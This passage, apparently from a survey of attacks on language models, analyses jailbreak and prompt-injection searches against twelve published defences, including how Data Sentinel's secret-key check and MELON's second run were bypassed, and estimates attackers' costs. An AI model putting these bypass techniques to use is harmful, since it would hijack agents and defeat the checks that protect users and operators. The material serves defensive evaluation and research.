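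Images are a harder test because a small random change to a picture seldom fools a model by itself. The researchers altered 57 photographs, within a fixed limit on each pixel, until the model no longer recognised the subject. With up to 1,000 queries against GPT-4o mini, attacks guided by comparisons succeeded on 50.8% of the pictures, and attacks guided by log-probabilities succeeded on 87.7%. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the rates were 47.4% and 82.5%. These gaps are too large to be chance, so withholding scores appears to make some searches less effective. Llama-3.2-90B was an exception, with 28.1% for comparisons and 10.5% for log-probabilities.

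Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack because they compare more accurately. Within the Qwen family, the attack's success rate on images rose with model size, from 5.3% to 21.0% to 47.4%, and the smallest model always chose the first picture, regardless of order. The pattern is weaker across other models. The attack succeeded 14.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 45.6% of the time on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

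A provider could train its models to refuse such comparisons. GPT-4o mini already refused them in the jailbreak tests, which left the attacker with no signal. Refusing is harder when the question looks harmless, since people often have good reasons to ask which of two texts would be more effective. Zhang and colleagues also suggest detecting accounts that send long runs of nearly identical queries.

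### Where gray-box access ends

By the usual definitions, this is a reply-only attack. Yet the search works much as it does with log-probabilities, because random search uses a score only to decide which of two candidates to keep, and an accurate comparison provides that decision directly. The attacker no longer learns how large each improvement is, and loses an easy way to correct mistakes. If each answer were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. But a model that always picks the first option would repeat the same error every time.

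Gray-box and reply-only access therefore differ partly in how much each query reveals and how reliably. Returning only text does not necessarily remove the feedback, because a capable model can describe its own tendencies in that text. This feedback does not automatically cover a separate defence. If a hidden detector screens the cooking assistant's inputs, the assistant can say which wording is more likely to get a limerick out of it, but it has no special knowledge of which wording the detector would pass. Zhang and colleagues did not test a separate detector.

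No replication on 2026 models appears to have been published. The most similar work, *Learning to Inject* (2026), trains a model to write prompt injections and also relies on comparisons between suffixes. A model separate from the target makes those comparisons, so the results don't show whether newer targets leak useful information about themselves.

Numeric scores can still guide attacks in 2026 where systems return them. *FlipJev* (2026) attacked models that grade the recorded actions of an AI agent for safety. Its search found one short suffix that moved the score towards "safe" on all 30 held-out records from one benchmark, though not always far enough to change the verdict. Neutral text of the same length changed the average score by at most 0.01, which shows that the suffix's content caused the shift. The comparison study lacks this kind of control.

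A yes-or-no verdict can be enough to guide an attack if the attacker can send enough queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, describes a search that learned only whether a safeguard had flagged each query. The search got past the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse, with a simple human-written jailbreak to handle the models' own refusals. It took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively, many of which were flagged. OpenAI had exempted the accounts used for the GPT-5 search from enforcement, and Davies and colleagues expect that an ordinary account would have been banned.

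## Attacks that use only replies, and defences that keep a secret

Davies and colleagues' search made hundreds of thousands of queries, each of which returned only a verdict. A written reply usually gives an attacker more information. It may show that the assistant took an instruction for a trick, or that it began to follow the instruction and then stopped. A person or a language model can read such a reply and think of a better wording.

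### One loop, with and without gradients

Nasr and colleagues describe attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next batch. GCG follows this loop, using gradients to propose candidates and the loss to score them. Nasr and colleagues built two programs that run the loop without gradients, and recruited people to run it by hand.

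In the reinforcement learning version, a language model that starts with no safety training writes the attacks. It sends a text to the defended system, sees the output and a score, reflects on both, and writes another text. Each session lasts five rounds, and its best score counts as the result. The program runs 32 sessions for each case and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring texts more likely. Against one defence, Data Sentinel, the early attempts all failed. Midway through training, the model found a few texts that partly worked and soon refined them into one that exploited details of the defence.

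In the evolutionary version, the language model stays fixed and the program keeps a store of past attempts. At each step, the program picks a few attempts, some good and some random, and shows them with their results to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes eight new ones. A second language model reads what the target did and grades each attempt from 1 to 10. These grades guide the search before any attempt has succeeded. The program also groups the stored attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best in each group, so that the store doesn't fill up with variations on one idea.

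Both programs can learn to raise the score without achieving the goal. In attacks on a defence called StruQ, where the goal was to make the model print a certain word, the attacker found that repeating the word many times made the model likely to echo it. This scored highly but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Why sentences are easier to search than tokens

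Suppose an attacker tells the cooking assistant that the website now publishes its recipes as limericks. If the assistant replies that it has no record of this policy, the attacker learns which part of the pretext failed and can add a reason for the change. The new version may differ from the old one by thirty tokens and still make sense, because the person or model writing it can choose words that fit together. GCG, by contrast, tests hundreds of swaps to change a single token.

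The difficulty of satisfying both a model and a filter also largely disappears, because ordinary sentences have low perplexity without an extra term in the loss, and the attacker isn't limited to twenty tokens. Many of the injections the evolutionary search found presented the attacker's task as a formality the assistant had to complete before it could help the user. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them, and the search mostly adapted known tricks to each case.

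The median successful search against an undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries, whereas a standard GCG run takes 256,000 trials. Each of the 13 queries involved a full run of the agent and a good deal of reasoning by the model that wrote the attack, so the two numbers can't be compared as measures of effort. Even so, an operator who hopes to protect a system by limiting queries would have to set a very low limit to stop such a search.

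### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Three work by prompting. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt tuned against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Google has not published the details of Model Armor. The remaining two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a secret.

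The feedback differed a good deal from one test to another.

| Defence | What the attacking program received | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | the agent's outputs | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | the agent's outputs | 95% |
| RPO | token probabilities and a judge's score | 98% |
| RPO, second attack | gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | token probabilities and a judge's score | 100% |
| StruQ | token probabilities | 100% |
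| MetaSecAlign | the agent's outputs | 96% |
| Protect AI | outputs, detector's confidence and verdict | 90% |
| PromptGuard | outputs, detector's confidence and verdict | 94% |
| PIGuard | outputs, detector's confidence and verdict | 71% |
| Model Armor | outputs, detector's confidence and verdict | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | token probabilities, including those of the secret | every case |
| MELON | the agent's outputs | 89% |

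Only four of the twelve defences therefore faced a program that worked from outputs alone. The reinforcement learning attacks used token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Someone attempting a prompt injection may not even see the outputs. The stranger who edits a recipe page, for example, doesn't see what the website's assistant does with it, and would have to open an account on the same service or build a similar agent to practise on.

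The tests of agent defences used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents handle email, chat and travel bookings. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's task hidden in something the agent reads. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The static attack in the next table is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The median number of queries covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed when there was no attack.

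| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 | 39% |
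| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 | 58% |

Even against the static template, Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor lowered the attack success rate on Gemini by only two to four percentage points. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. On these figures, that value is clear for PIGuard, smaller for Protect AI, and slight for PromptGuard and Model Armor. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

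The defences look somewhat better on GPT-5 Mini. The static template never worked on it, with or without a defence, so a static test would have made every defence look perfect. The search succeeded on 75% of scenarios without a defence and on about half with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts per scenario would raise these rates, but they didn't run them. Each figure comes from one search per scenario, and they report that results vary a lot between runs, so small differences in this column mean little.

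Whether a test should give the attacker this much computing power is a separate dispute. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so it needed little of the computing power it was allowed.

### People against programs

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with 40 challenges, also based on AgentDojo. Contestants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned whether the attack had worked. They produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

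The contest and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them. The contestants as a group succeeded on all 29, and the best of them needed as few as 50 queries. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario, while the search had one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The group's advantage may therefore come as much from the number and variety of people as from human ingenuity.

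The success rate per submission is harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 9.3% with no defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard, although adding a detector is very unlikely to have made the agent easier to fool. The contest rewarded short injections, so participants who found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and a few of them could raise the rate for a whole challenge.

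### An attacker trained on replies alone

Nasr and colleagues tailored each attack to the defence it targeted and used a proprietary model to write the attack. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, tried to build one attacker that works on any system without such tailoring. This attacker sees only the system's replies, so it is a cleaner test of the reply-only setting.

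The attacker is an open diffusion language model with eight billion parameters that writes prompts of 32 tokens. The target responds to each prompt, and StrongREJECT grades the response. The program then pairs high-graded prompts with low-graded ones and trains the attacker to prefer the better prompt in each pair. The improved attacker writes the next batch, and after several cycles it produces fluent prompts that the target tends to answer. No gradient has to pass through the target, so the target can be a chain of models and filters.

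Limbach and colleagues trained on 60 requests from JailbreakBench and tested on the other 40. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 512 attempts was graded above 0.8. The detector in the table, PolyGuard, checks both prompts and replies and substitutes a fixed refusal when it finds something harmful.

| Target | Trained attacker | Best of seven other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 88% |
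| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | 65% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 72% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers and detector | 57% | 20% |

The attacker learned about the detector only from refusals, and the detector lowered the attacker's success rate by 32 percentage points on one model and 15 on the other. Hidden detectors therefore gave some protection against an attacker who sees only replies, but most attacks still succeeded within 512 attempts. In the same experiment, GCG had full access to the parameters but scored 0% against Circuit Breakers, so an operator who tested the defence only with GCG would have greatly overestimated its strength.

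The group also attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model whose provider puts an undisclosed content classifier in front of it. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85.0% of requests, and one trained on Qwen2.5-32B and transferred to GLM succeeded on 92.5%. Two earlier attacks, tested for comparison, succeeded on 22.5% and 27.5%.

These rates are too high, because the judge makes mistakes and the attacker learned from its grades. One of the researchers labelled a sample of highly graded replies without knowing which attack had produced them, and the group used the labels to correct the rates. If a share p of the judge's positive grades are right, and a request has K of them, the chance that at least one is right is

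1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 40%, a request with one positive grade counts as 40% of a success, and one with five counts as 92%. The formula treats the judge's errors as independent, but a judge that misgrades one reply may misgrade similar replies in the same way, so the correction may be too small. Limbach and colleagues found that automated judges overstated success by up to 213%. After the correction, the trained attacker still did much better than the untrained model it started from, and its success rate against GLM remained high.

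The researchers first planned to attack OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments even though they had a research grant for such testing. They avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons. An attack that needs hundreds of failed attempts is easy to notice, and banning the account stops it even if the attack would eventually have got past the detector.

### Data Sentinel and its key

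A defence can also try to keep a secret that the attacker could not learn from any number of replies. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a random seven-character key to detect hidden instructions. Before the assistant reads a web page, a separate detection model receives an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then receives the page. If the model repeats the key, the page is presumably harmless; if not, the model has probably obeyed an instruction hidden in the page.

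This works better when injections easily divert the detection model, so Liu and colleagues trained it to be more susceptible to them than an ordinary model. They alternated between optimising injections against it with GCG and training it to fail the key test on those injections while still passing on clean text. On existing attacks, the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections.

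The threat model follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the detection model's parameters and the wording of the instruction, and lacks only the key, which the operator can replace at any time. The key is seven random characters, which nobody could guess in practice.

An attacker doesn't have to guess the key. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the detection model reads the key and the attacker's text in the same prompt. The attacker can therefore write an injection that tells a model to repeat the key if the prompt asks for it, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detection model repeats the key, so the page passes. The assistant then reads the page in a prompt that doesn't ask for a key, and carries out the attacker's task. This attack needed no optimisation and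 no access to parameters. In the cases most favourable to the attacker, the detector caught only 1.5% of the injections, and the assistant carried out up to 88% of the attacker's tasks. Training the detection model to be more easily misled by injections weakened the defence, because the model then followed the conditional instruction more readily.

The key stayed secret throughout, but secrecy hid it only from people, and the attack instructs a model that can see it. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues asked models to compare two attacks, the models supplied information that the operator had withheld.

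Nasr and colleagues reached the same result with a different method. Their reinforcement learning attacker had to make a model check a text for spam when the user had asked it to classify the text's sentiment. The injection it found presented spam detection as the main task and sentiment classification as a step towards it. The detector missed the injection every time, and the model performed the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would. Liu and colleagues had noted that their detector is weaker when the injected task is the same as the user's, and this injection made the two tasks less distinct.

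The score in that attack included the probability that the detection model would repeat the key. An outsider could not measure this probability on the real system. But Liu and colleagues' assumptions allow an attacker to have a copy of the detection model, and that attacker could invent keys and measure the probability on the copy.

Data Sentinel also did much worse on agents than on the tasks Liu and colleagues had used. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; not the Google DeepMind group) later included it in a comparison on AgentDojo, where it missed 48.8% of the injected texts even though the attacks were standard templates.

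### MELON and its second run

MELON, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, protects agents that use tools. It rests on the observation that an agent under the control of an injection no longer depends much on what the user asked for. At each step the defence works as follows:

1. The agent decides on its next action as usual, from the user's request and everything its tools have returned.
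2. A second run receives the same tool results, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request. The prompt asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds.
3. MELON stores every tool call that the second run makes, now or at earlier steps.
4. If the agent's next action includes a call that closely resembles a stored one, MELON stops the agent before it acts.

Suppose the user wants a shopping list for a soup, and the recipe page contains a hidden request to email a limerick to a stranger. The second run omits the user's request, but the model reads the hidden one and tries to send the email. If the model tries to send the same email in the real run, the page must have caused it. If it only writes the list, MELON lets the real run continue, even though the page contains an injection.

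Storing old calls matters because the real run may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's. Comparing only the tool calls matters even more. When Zhu and colleagues compared the calls together with their accompanying text, the attack success rate in one test rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

In tests with four attack templates on 629 cases from AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24% on GPT-4o and from 28.5% to 1.27% on Llama-3.3-70B. The defence roughly doubles the number of model calls. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 80% to 68%, partly because it stopped agents whose users had asked them to follow instructions on a web page. MELON doesn't check the agent's written replies, and most of the attacks it missed worked through them, for instance by getting the agent to recommend an expensive purchase.

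Zhu and colleagues also offer a guarantee for a version with n different neutral prompts. If μ is the average similarity between the attacked agent's action and the actions in the second runs, and θ is the level that triggers the alarm, then

P(missed attack) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With 100 prompts, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. It holds only if μ is greater than θ and each prompt is an independent test. If an injection stays inactive in the second runs, μ falls below θ, and adding prompts makes the wrong verdict more likely.

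Nasr and colleagues found such injections by giving their evolutionary search the MELON paper and its code. The search soon found texts whose attack instructions applied only while the agent was working on the user's request. In any other situation, the texts instructed the model to do something harmless.

### What the attacker gained by knowing

Nasr and colleagues also ran the search without telling it anything about MELON. On Llama-3.3-70B the results were:

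| Condition | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 100% |
| MELON, unknown to the attacker | 76% |
| MELON, known to the attacker | 95% |

Of the tests of language models described so far, this one comes closest to directly measuring how much it helps to keep a defence secret. MELON lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points when the attacker didn't know about it and by 5 when the attacker did, so most of the protection that remained depended on secrecy. But even when the attacker didn't know about MELON, about three quarters of the attacks succeeded, because the search had by chance found texts that triggered the harmful action only in the real run.

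If both rates cover the 80 scenarios, they correspond to about 61 and 76 successes, a larger gap than the choice of scenarios would produce by chance. Results vary a lot between runs, though, so repeating each search might have narrowed or widened the gap. The comparison also covers only one defence, one model and one search program.

More importantly, the uninformed attacker was ignorant only at the start. It could send up to 800 queries to the defended system and see what the agent did each time, which is enough to work around an obstacle without understanding it. The gap could be much larger for an attacker who must plant a single email without testing it first, but the experiment doesn't measure that case.

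The comparison also doesn't separate the kinds of secret. The informed attacker learned both that MELON makes a second run and roughly what the hidden prompt asks for. An operator can easily change the prompt. Zhu and colleagues printed an example in their paper and got similar results with four others. One was a reworded version of the same instruction, and the rest asked for sentiment analysis, a grammar check or a translation. Changing the prompt would defeat an injection written to stay inactive when the model is asked to summarise. It probably wouldn't defeat one written to act only when the model is given the user's task, and some of the successful texts were of this second type. Against those, the useful secret is the user's task, which the benchmark reveals but a real attacker may have to guess.

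The contest provides a little more evidence because its participants did not know that a defence might be present, but it had no informed group for comparison. With MELON, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, but rose from 1.9% to 2.4% on GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting.

Attackers may also do worse when they don't know which defence is in use. Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defences of agents, including paraphrasing, three kinds of detector, several changes to the prompt, and further training of the model. With full access and strings optimised for each defence, the attack success rate exceeded 50% against all eight. One fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones on one agent and 10% on the other. Each string usually did worse against the other defences than against the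 one it was made for. These strings came from token search on two small models, and persuasive sentences may well transfer better between defences.

Combining several defences would add to the attacker's uncertainty, but Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested his own set of detectors. Twenty inputs tuned against one detector reduced its detection rate from 100% to 0%, but the full set still caught all 20. The attacker did not try to evade the other detectors, and 20 inputs is a very small sample. Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past combined detectors, but they give no separate rates for combinations.

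### PromptArmor and the strength of its test

PromptArmor, which Shi and colleagues published in July 2025, does not rely on a secret. It prompts a general-purpose language model to check each tool result for an injection and quote any it finds. A program then deletes the quoted words and passes the rest to the agent, which can carry on with the user's task. With GPT-4.1 as both the detector and the agent, the success rate of four standard attack templates on AgentDojo fell from 54.5% to zero. The defence flagged 0.56% of clean texts and missed 0.13% of injected ones.

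The results depend on the screening model's reading comprehension. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections, apparently because it couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection", and still missed 16% when the prompt defined it. Among the open Qwen3 models, the smallest was useless and the one with 32 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4.1. Earlier researchers had concluded that simply asking a model to find injections doesn't work, and Shi and colleagues attribute that conclusion partly to the weaker models of the time.

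Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against an adaptive attack using a program described in *AgentVigil* (2025). The program starts from a collection of injection templates, rewrites them, scores each by how often it succeeds and on how many tasks, and uses a tree search to decide which to develop further. They ran the program once against undefended agents and once against agents with PromptArmor, and kept the five best templates from each run.

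| Templates developed against | Success on undefended agents | Success with PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agents | 70.48% | 0.00% |
| Agents with PromptArmor | 36.99% | 0.34% |

The first column suggests that the adaptive attack was not strong, so its 0.34% success rate is weak evidence for PromptArmor. The templates developed against PromptArmor were only about half as good at hijacking an agent with no defence. Some loss is natural, since hiding an instruction may make it less forceful, but the templates gained almost nothing against the defence in return. The more likely explanation is that the program learns from successes and had hardly any, so it had little basis for preferring one template to another.

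That failure to learn is itself a form of protection. An attacker who relies on counting successes can't make progress against a defence that blocks nearly everything and doesn't reveal which failed attempts came closer. The evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues avoids this problem because its second language model grades failed attempts by what the agent did with them. It also writes a new injection for each scenario, whereas the same five templates were used for all of them. Zhan and colleagues' results give another reason for caution. One of their eight defences also asked a language model whether a text contained an attack, and optimised strings lowered its detection rate from 34% to 0% on one agent, though this was a white-box attack on Vicuna-7B, a far weaker model than GPT-4.1.

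Nasr and colleagues did not attack PromptArmor. Its reported attack success rate is lower than the rates first reported for most of the twelve defences they did attack, but MELON, one of those twelve, had an equally low rate before it faced a stronger search.

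## The attacker's cost as a measure of protection

A defence that can be broken may still protect a system if breaking it costs more than it yields. An attacker who succeeds with probability P, values success at V and has to spend C comes out ahead only if

P × V > C

A defence helps by lowering P or raising C, and how much it must change them depends on V. A prankster might pay a dollar to see the cooking assistant write a limerick. If the same assistant could place orders with the website's suppliers, a successful prompt injection might be worth thousands of dollars to a thief, who would take a stronger defence to deter.

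In computer security, the work factor of a system is the computational effort an attacker needs to breach it. With good encryption, a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Ehghaghi and colleagues wanted a comparable measure for language models, because a success rate alone does not show how much effort an attack took. If one model complies at the first attempt and another at the tenth, both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts.

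### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and count them in trillions (TFLOPs). Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2 × N × L operations, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. Unlike hours or dollars, this count doesn't depend on the hardware or its rental price.

Each attack stops at its first success or after λ steps. For every λ they calculate

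risk(λ) = share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within λ steps

compute(λ) = average operations spent per request by that point

Plotting risk against compute as λ increases gives a risk-compute curve. They summarise it by the compute needed to reach 50% success:

C₅₀ = the smallest compute(λ) for which risk(λ) ≥ 50%

The study used three attacks, each for at most ten steps. GCG ran 128 trials per step. In PAIR, a seven-billion-parameter model rewrote the request after each refusal. The third attack inserted the request into a template picked at random from eight ready-made ones. The study covered ten models, one of which was attacked only with suffixes transferred from a surrogate. The table gives C₅₀ in TFLOPs for some of the other nine on HarmBench, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

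| Model | GCG | Iterative rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest made GCG twenty times as expensive but the templates less than three times. An operator who tested only with GCG would conclude that the larger model was far safer. But an attacker can choose the method, so the relevant figure is the lowest in each row:

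work factor = the smallest cost among all the attacks available

On Qwen2.5-7B, template attacks need the least compute, at 22.8 TFLOPs. A defence that made GCG take a hundred times as much compute but had no effect on templates would leave that minimum unchanged. This is a problem for perplexity filters and random character changes, which work best against optimised gibberish and do little to stop ordinary sentences like those in templates.

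The extra safety training in the last row, which used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, had the opposite fault. It somewhat increased the compute needed for rewriting and template attacks, but it also allowed GCG to reach 50% success at 189 TFLOPs, a rate GCG had never reached on the original model.

The seventeenfold gap between GCG and templates mostly reflects the compute each GCG step takes, not the difficulty of the search. By the paper's formula, one step on a seven-billion-parameter model takes nearly 200 TFLOPs, so the average attack on Qwen2.5-7B had run for only about two steps when half the requests had succeeded. Two steps can change at most two tokens, so the model must have had little resistance to many of these requests even before the attack.

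The judge was also lenient. In one of the paper's examples, a request for help with downloading pirated files unnoticed had become a question about sharing open-source software by the tenth rewrite, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. Rewriting may therefore take more effort than the table suggests if the attacker wants an answer to the original question. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to a separate defence, so their curves measure only the resistance of the models themselves.

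### From steps to hours

A standard GCG run is much longer than the ones in this experiment. For a model with seven billion parameters and inputs of 100 tokens, the same formulas give:

- one forward pass: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² operations
- one step, with 512 candidates and a gradient worth about three forward passes: 515 × 1.4 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10¹⁴
- 500 steps: 3.6 × 10¹⁷

A graphics processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the computation in half an hour. Real programs are often slower. On their larger models, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed up to ten hours on one processor for 200 requests of ten steps each. By the same formula, that is at most about the same amount of arithmetic. An attacker should therefore expect to need between half an hour and half a day for each suffix, depending on the hardware and the program.

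Nasr and colleagues argued that a defence gives no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. Eight processors could complete about 380 standard GCG runs in a day at the faster speed, or about 19 at the slower one. A defence would therefore have to multiply the attacker's work by about 19 to 380, depending on the speed, to occupy this small cluster for a day, and by their standard it would still give no real security.

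The filters tested so far add much less. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that extend over several turns of conversation, proposes a simple way to combine a fall in success with a rise in effort. *TRACE* defines

cost per success = average budget per request ÷ attack success rate

and rates a defence by dividing this cost by the same figure for the undefended model. The table applies the formula to the random search that Boreiko and colleagues ran against Llama-2-7B. They report median operations, not averages, so the results are rough. The times assume 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

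| Filter | Success | Median operations | Operations per success | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3 minutes |
| Pairs of tokens | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ | 7 minutes |
| Language model, in windows | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 31 minutes |

The windowed filter of 2023 increases the computing time for each successful attack about tenfold, but only from three minutes to half an hour. A better search program could cancel most of that increase, even if it wasn't designed to beat the filter.

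*Beyond Attack Success Rate* combines the two quantities differently, by giving a success less credit the more steps it took. The score is convenient for ranking attacks, but an operator cannot work out from it what an attack would cost, which the comparison with V requires.

### Costs that compute leaves out

Computation is often the least demanding part of an attack on a commercial service. An attacker who needs feedback from the real system also has to send it queries, which the operator can count, limit and search for patterns.

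If a search triggers 300,000 flags and the operator closes an account after 100 of them, the attacker needs 3,000 accounts, each perhaps with its own phone number and payment card. Davies and colleagues, whose searches were on this scale, suggest that operators could detect such attacks by monitoring queries in batches. But closing accounts after 100 flags would not stop the search by Nasr and colleagues that typically broke an undefended agent in 13 queries, or a suffix prepared on a surrogate.

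A monitor that judges each message separately lets an attacker keep searching until a message passes. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier messages and can react when many are similar. This worked for image classifiers because only attackers sent long runs of nearly identical pictures. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that ordinary users of language models often send similar requests too, so the monitor must also decide whether a group of similar messages is harmful.

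Bans also depend on the operator recognising banned users who return. They deter a user attempting a jailbreak more than an attacker who plants an instruction on a web page, since that attacker may have no account to lose.

#### Human time

People's time is harder to price than computing. The prizes in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues came to $500 per challenge, and contestants beat every challenge. The true cost was probably higher, since most participants presumably won nothing. But an attacker may get similar work for free, because people publish jailbreaks for amusement or reputation.

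In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how much expertise can save an attacker. Working with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, they collected 67 known jailbreak techniques that can be combined in more than a hundred million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations, and 500 chosen by one experienced tester, on the flagship models of July 2026. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area, such as chemistry or computer security.

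| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The tester's choices were universal about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The dollar figures leave out that expertise and the work of building the tools, which the attacker is assumed to have already. They may still overstate a capable attacker's cost, because the study excluded every method that adapts to the target's replies.

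Finding no working combinations is encouraging but doesn't establish a high work factor. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 working combinations in a pool of a hundred million. The 500 combinations the tester chose also failed, which makes success with little effort less likely, but only for an attacker using these techniques.

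Timm and colleagues also point out that some attackers can choose which model to attack. Someone who wants a harmful answer from any model faces the work factor of the least protected model that can give it, so one company's expensive safeguards may only send the attacker to a competitor. An attacker who wants to hijack a particular website's assistant can't switch to another model.

#### Reuse

A high cost of discovery gives little protection if the attacker can spread it over many uses. If finding an attack costs D, each use costs m, and the attacker uses it on n targets, then

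cost per target = D / n + m

*AutoRISE* (2026) describes agents that develop jailbreak strategies through commercial interfaces. Two development runs cost a total of $116, and testing the resulting strategies on another model cost $1 to $3. At $2 per model, the total cost is $118 for one target, or about $4.30 per target for fifty. Most of the money went on language models that judged the results. An attacker who can easily recognise success might avoid that expense.

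Operators can shorten how long an attack stays useful. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks for their tests because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a broader plan, in which an imaginary developer suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and adds the reported ones to its training data. The developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay, so that cheap ones don't stay on sale for long.

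The same plan calls for hired testers to try to get past the safeguards, and for a curve showing how much effort each of them needs. The curve reflects human time, bans and patches, which a count of operations leaves out. But it depends on the testers' skill, and a better tester might find a way in that takes much less effort.

### What the defender pays

A defence is worth having only if the harm it prevents is greater than the burden it places on the operator and the users. Because attacks are usually rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can outweigh the benefit.

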